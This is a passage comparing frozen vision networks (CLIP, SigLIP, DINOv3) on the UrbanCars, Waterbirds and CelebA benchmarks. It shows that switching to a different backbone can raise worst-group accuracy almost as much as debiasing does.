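Replacing the pre-trained network can help almost as much as debiasing it. Mertia and colleagues repeated their UrbanCars experiment with SigLIP, which, like the original network, was trained on images and text, and with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. All three networks are large vision transformers, and each result comes from a single run. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

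| Frozen network | Overall, undebiased | Hardest group, undebiased | Hardest group, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.87 | 38.71 | 83.87 |
| SigLIP | 87.70 | 62.90 | 87.10 |
| DINOv3 | 92.34 | 80.65 | 83.87 |

(For the same undebiased CLIP classifier, the paper's main results give an overall accuracy of 81.18%, with identical results in the hardest group.)

Without any debiasing, switching from CLIP to DINOv3 raised accuracy in the hardest group by 42 points, almost as much as the 45 points gained by debiasing CLIP. Debiasing DINOv3 added only 3.2 points, or two images out of 62. An accuracy of 80.6% on 62 images has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benefit of debiasing DINOv3 is uncertain, but the undebiased networks clearly differ.

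Zhu and colleagues' results show that a stronger network does not always fix low worst-group accuracy. When they replaced the CLIP ResNet-50 with the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, the worst-group accuracy of an undebiased linear classifier rose from 7.9% to 65.9% on Waterbirds, but only from 11.9% to 28.3% on CelebA. The same change raised the worst-group accuracy of GroupDRO, which uses full group labels, by 15.7 points on Waterbirds and 4.2 on CelebA.

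Trying another frozen network takes one pass over the images and a linear fit. A developer who already has a group-labelled test set should therefore compare a few networks before paying for more group labels to train on.
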